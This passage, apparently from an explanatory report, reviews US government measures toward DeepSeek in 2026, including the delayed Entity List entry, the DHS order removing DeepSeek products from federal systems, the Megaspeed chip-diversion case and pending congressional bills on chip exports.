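A listing would have changed little for Blackwells. Sending them to China already required a licence that BIS presumed it would refuse, and smugglers who ignored that rule would probably have ignored this one too. A listing could have affected H200 sales much more, because BIS had agreed to consider those case by case. DeepSeek would probably also have had trouble getting less advanced hardware, commercial software and the kind of technical help that Moolenaar accused Nvidia of providing. Americans could still have downloaded DeepSeek's models, because the list restricts only what people supply to a company.

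### Was the Blackwell claim a reason for the listing?

The committee approved DeepSeek before the official spoke, so the claim can't have been a reason for its decision. The members could have seen earlier intelligence about the same chips, but there is no public evidence that they did.

The government has not published its reasons for the approval. Reuters' June story mentioned the State Department official's 2025 allegations and the accusations of distillation, but not the Blackwells. The reporters included these accusations as background, and they are not the committee's reasoning. Anthropic, for example, published its accusation only after the committee had acted.

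The claim also did not persuade the administration to publish the entry. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was evidently still avoiding new Chinese listings four months after the official spoke. He could have believed the whole claim and still thought that the harm to rare earth supplies would outweigh the benefits of a listing.

China's foreign ministry responded to the June report with its usual criticism of the Entity List, but Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) also quoted an expert who called the delay, if true, "a positive signal". Beijing was also holding back penalties. In November it extended its suspension of trade and investment restrictions on certain American companies by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

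### The order against DeepSeek's products

The toughest public measure against DeepSeek in 2026 concerned data rather than chips. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order is dated 24 July, but the government didn't publish it until 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Its legal basis is a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. The reported concern was the risk to sensitive information (EconoTimes, *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems*, 2026).

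The order also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek's technology. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) found it unclear how this would apply to models that other developers had adapted from DeepSeek's models or trained on their outputs. The order does not apply to national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions.

This order limits what the government takes from DeepSeek, while an Entity List entry would limit what suppliers could send the company. The order was also likely to provoke Beijing less, which may be why the administration issued it without yet listing the company.

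### Megaspeed and the measures of November 2026

The administration changed its approach to export controls in November, for reasons that had little to do with DeepSeek. News reports said US officials suspected Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, of spying for China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a close personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive, resigned on 12 November and returned to the job later that month. Other reports said the Commerce Department had suspended an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia contacted the department.

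Lawmakers of both parties then criticised the department. Shepardson (2026), in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*, reports that some of them faulted Lutnick for leaving dozens of Chinese companies off the Entity List, and cites the DeepSeek delay as an example. The White House said President Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick.

On 16 November BIS issued its rule on remote access. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". DePue had published his analysis of V4's weights four days earlier, but three parts of the government worked on the rule, so they had almost certainly started before his analysis appeared.

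A week later the Commerce Department made its first additions to the Entity List in more than a year. It listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not say any of them had done so, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. One of the seven is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). None is in China, so the department may have resumed listings while still trying to avoid a direct confrontation with Beijing.

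### Has anyone investigated DeepSeek's chips?

The government has not announced an investigation specifically into DeepSeek's chips, or any charge or fine. The BIS inquiry that became public in July was not limited to Moonshot, so it could include DeepSeek. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but nobody has publicly connected that case to DeepSeek.

The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that there is no investigation. US officials began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, but the Commerce and Justice departments did not disclose that request until November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews. An investigation of DeepSeek that began in February 2026 could easily still be secret.

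### What was still undecided in December 2026

In early December the Commerce Department had still not published DeepSeek's Entity List entry. Congress was considering several bills that would affect Chinese companies' access to chips. One was the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the ban on selling Blackwells to China into law for at least 18 months. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expected Congress to pass it by the end of the year. Until it passes, the administration can relax the ban by changing its own rules. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that senators were also considering requiring chips to carry technology that could reveal whether someone had diverted them.

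By then, McGuire mainly wanted to find out how many chips Megaspeed had received and where they had gone. He also pointed out that the controls still do not stop sellers from supplying advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations inside the United States. Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, according to Mollman (2026) in *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*. Senators could then ask him why DeepSeek is still not on the list.
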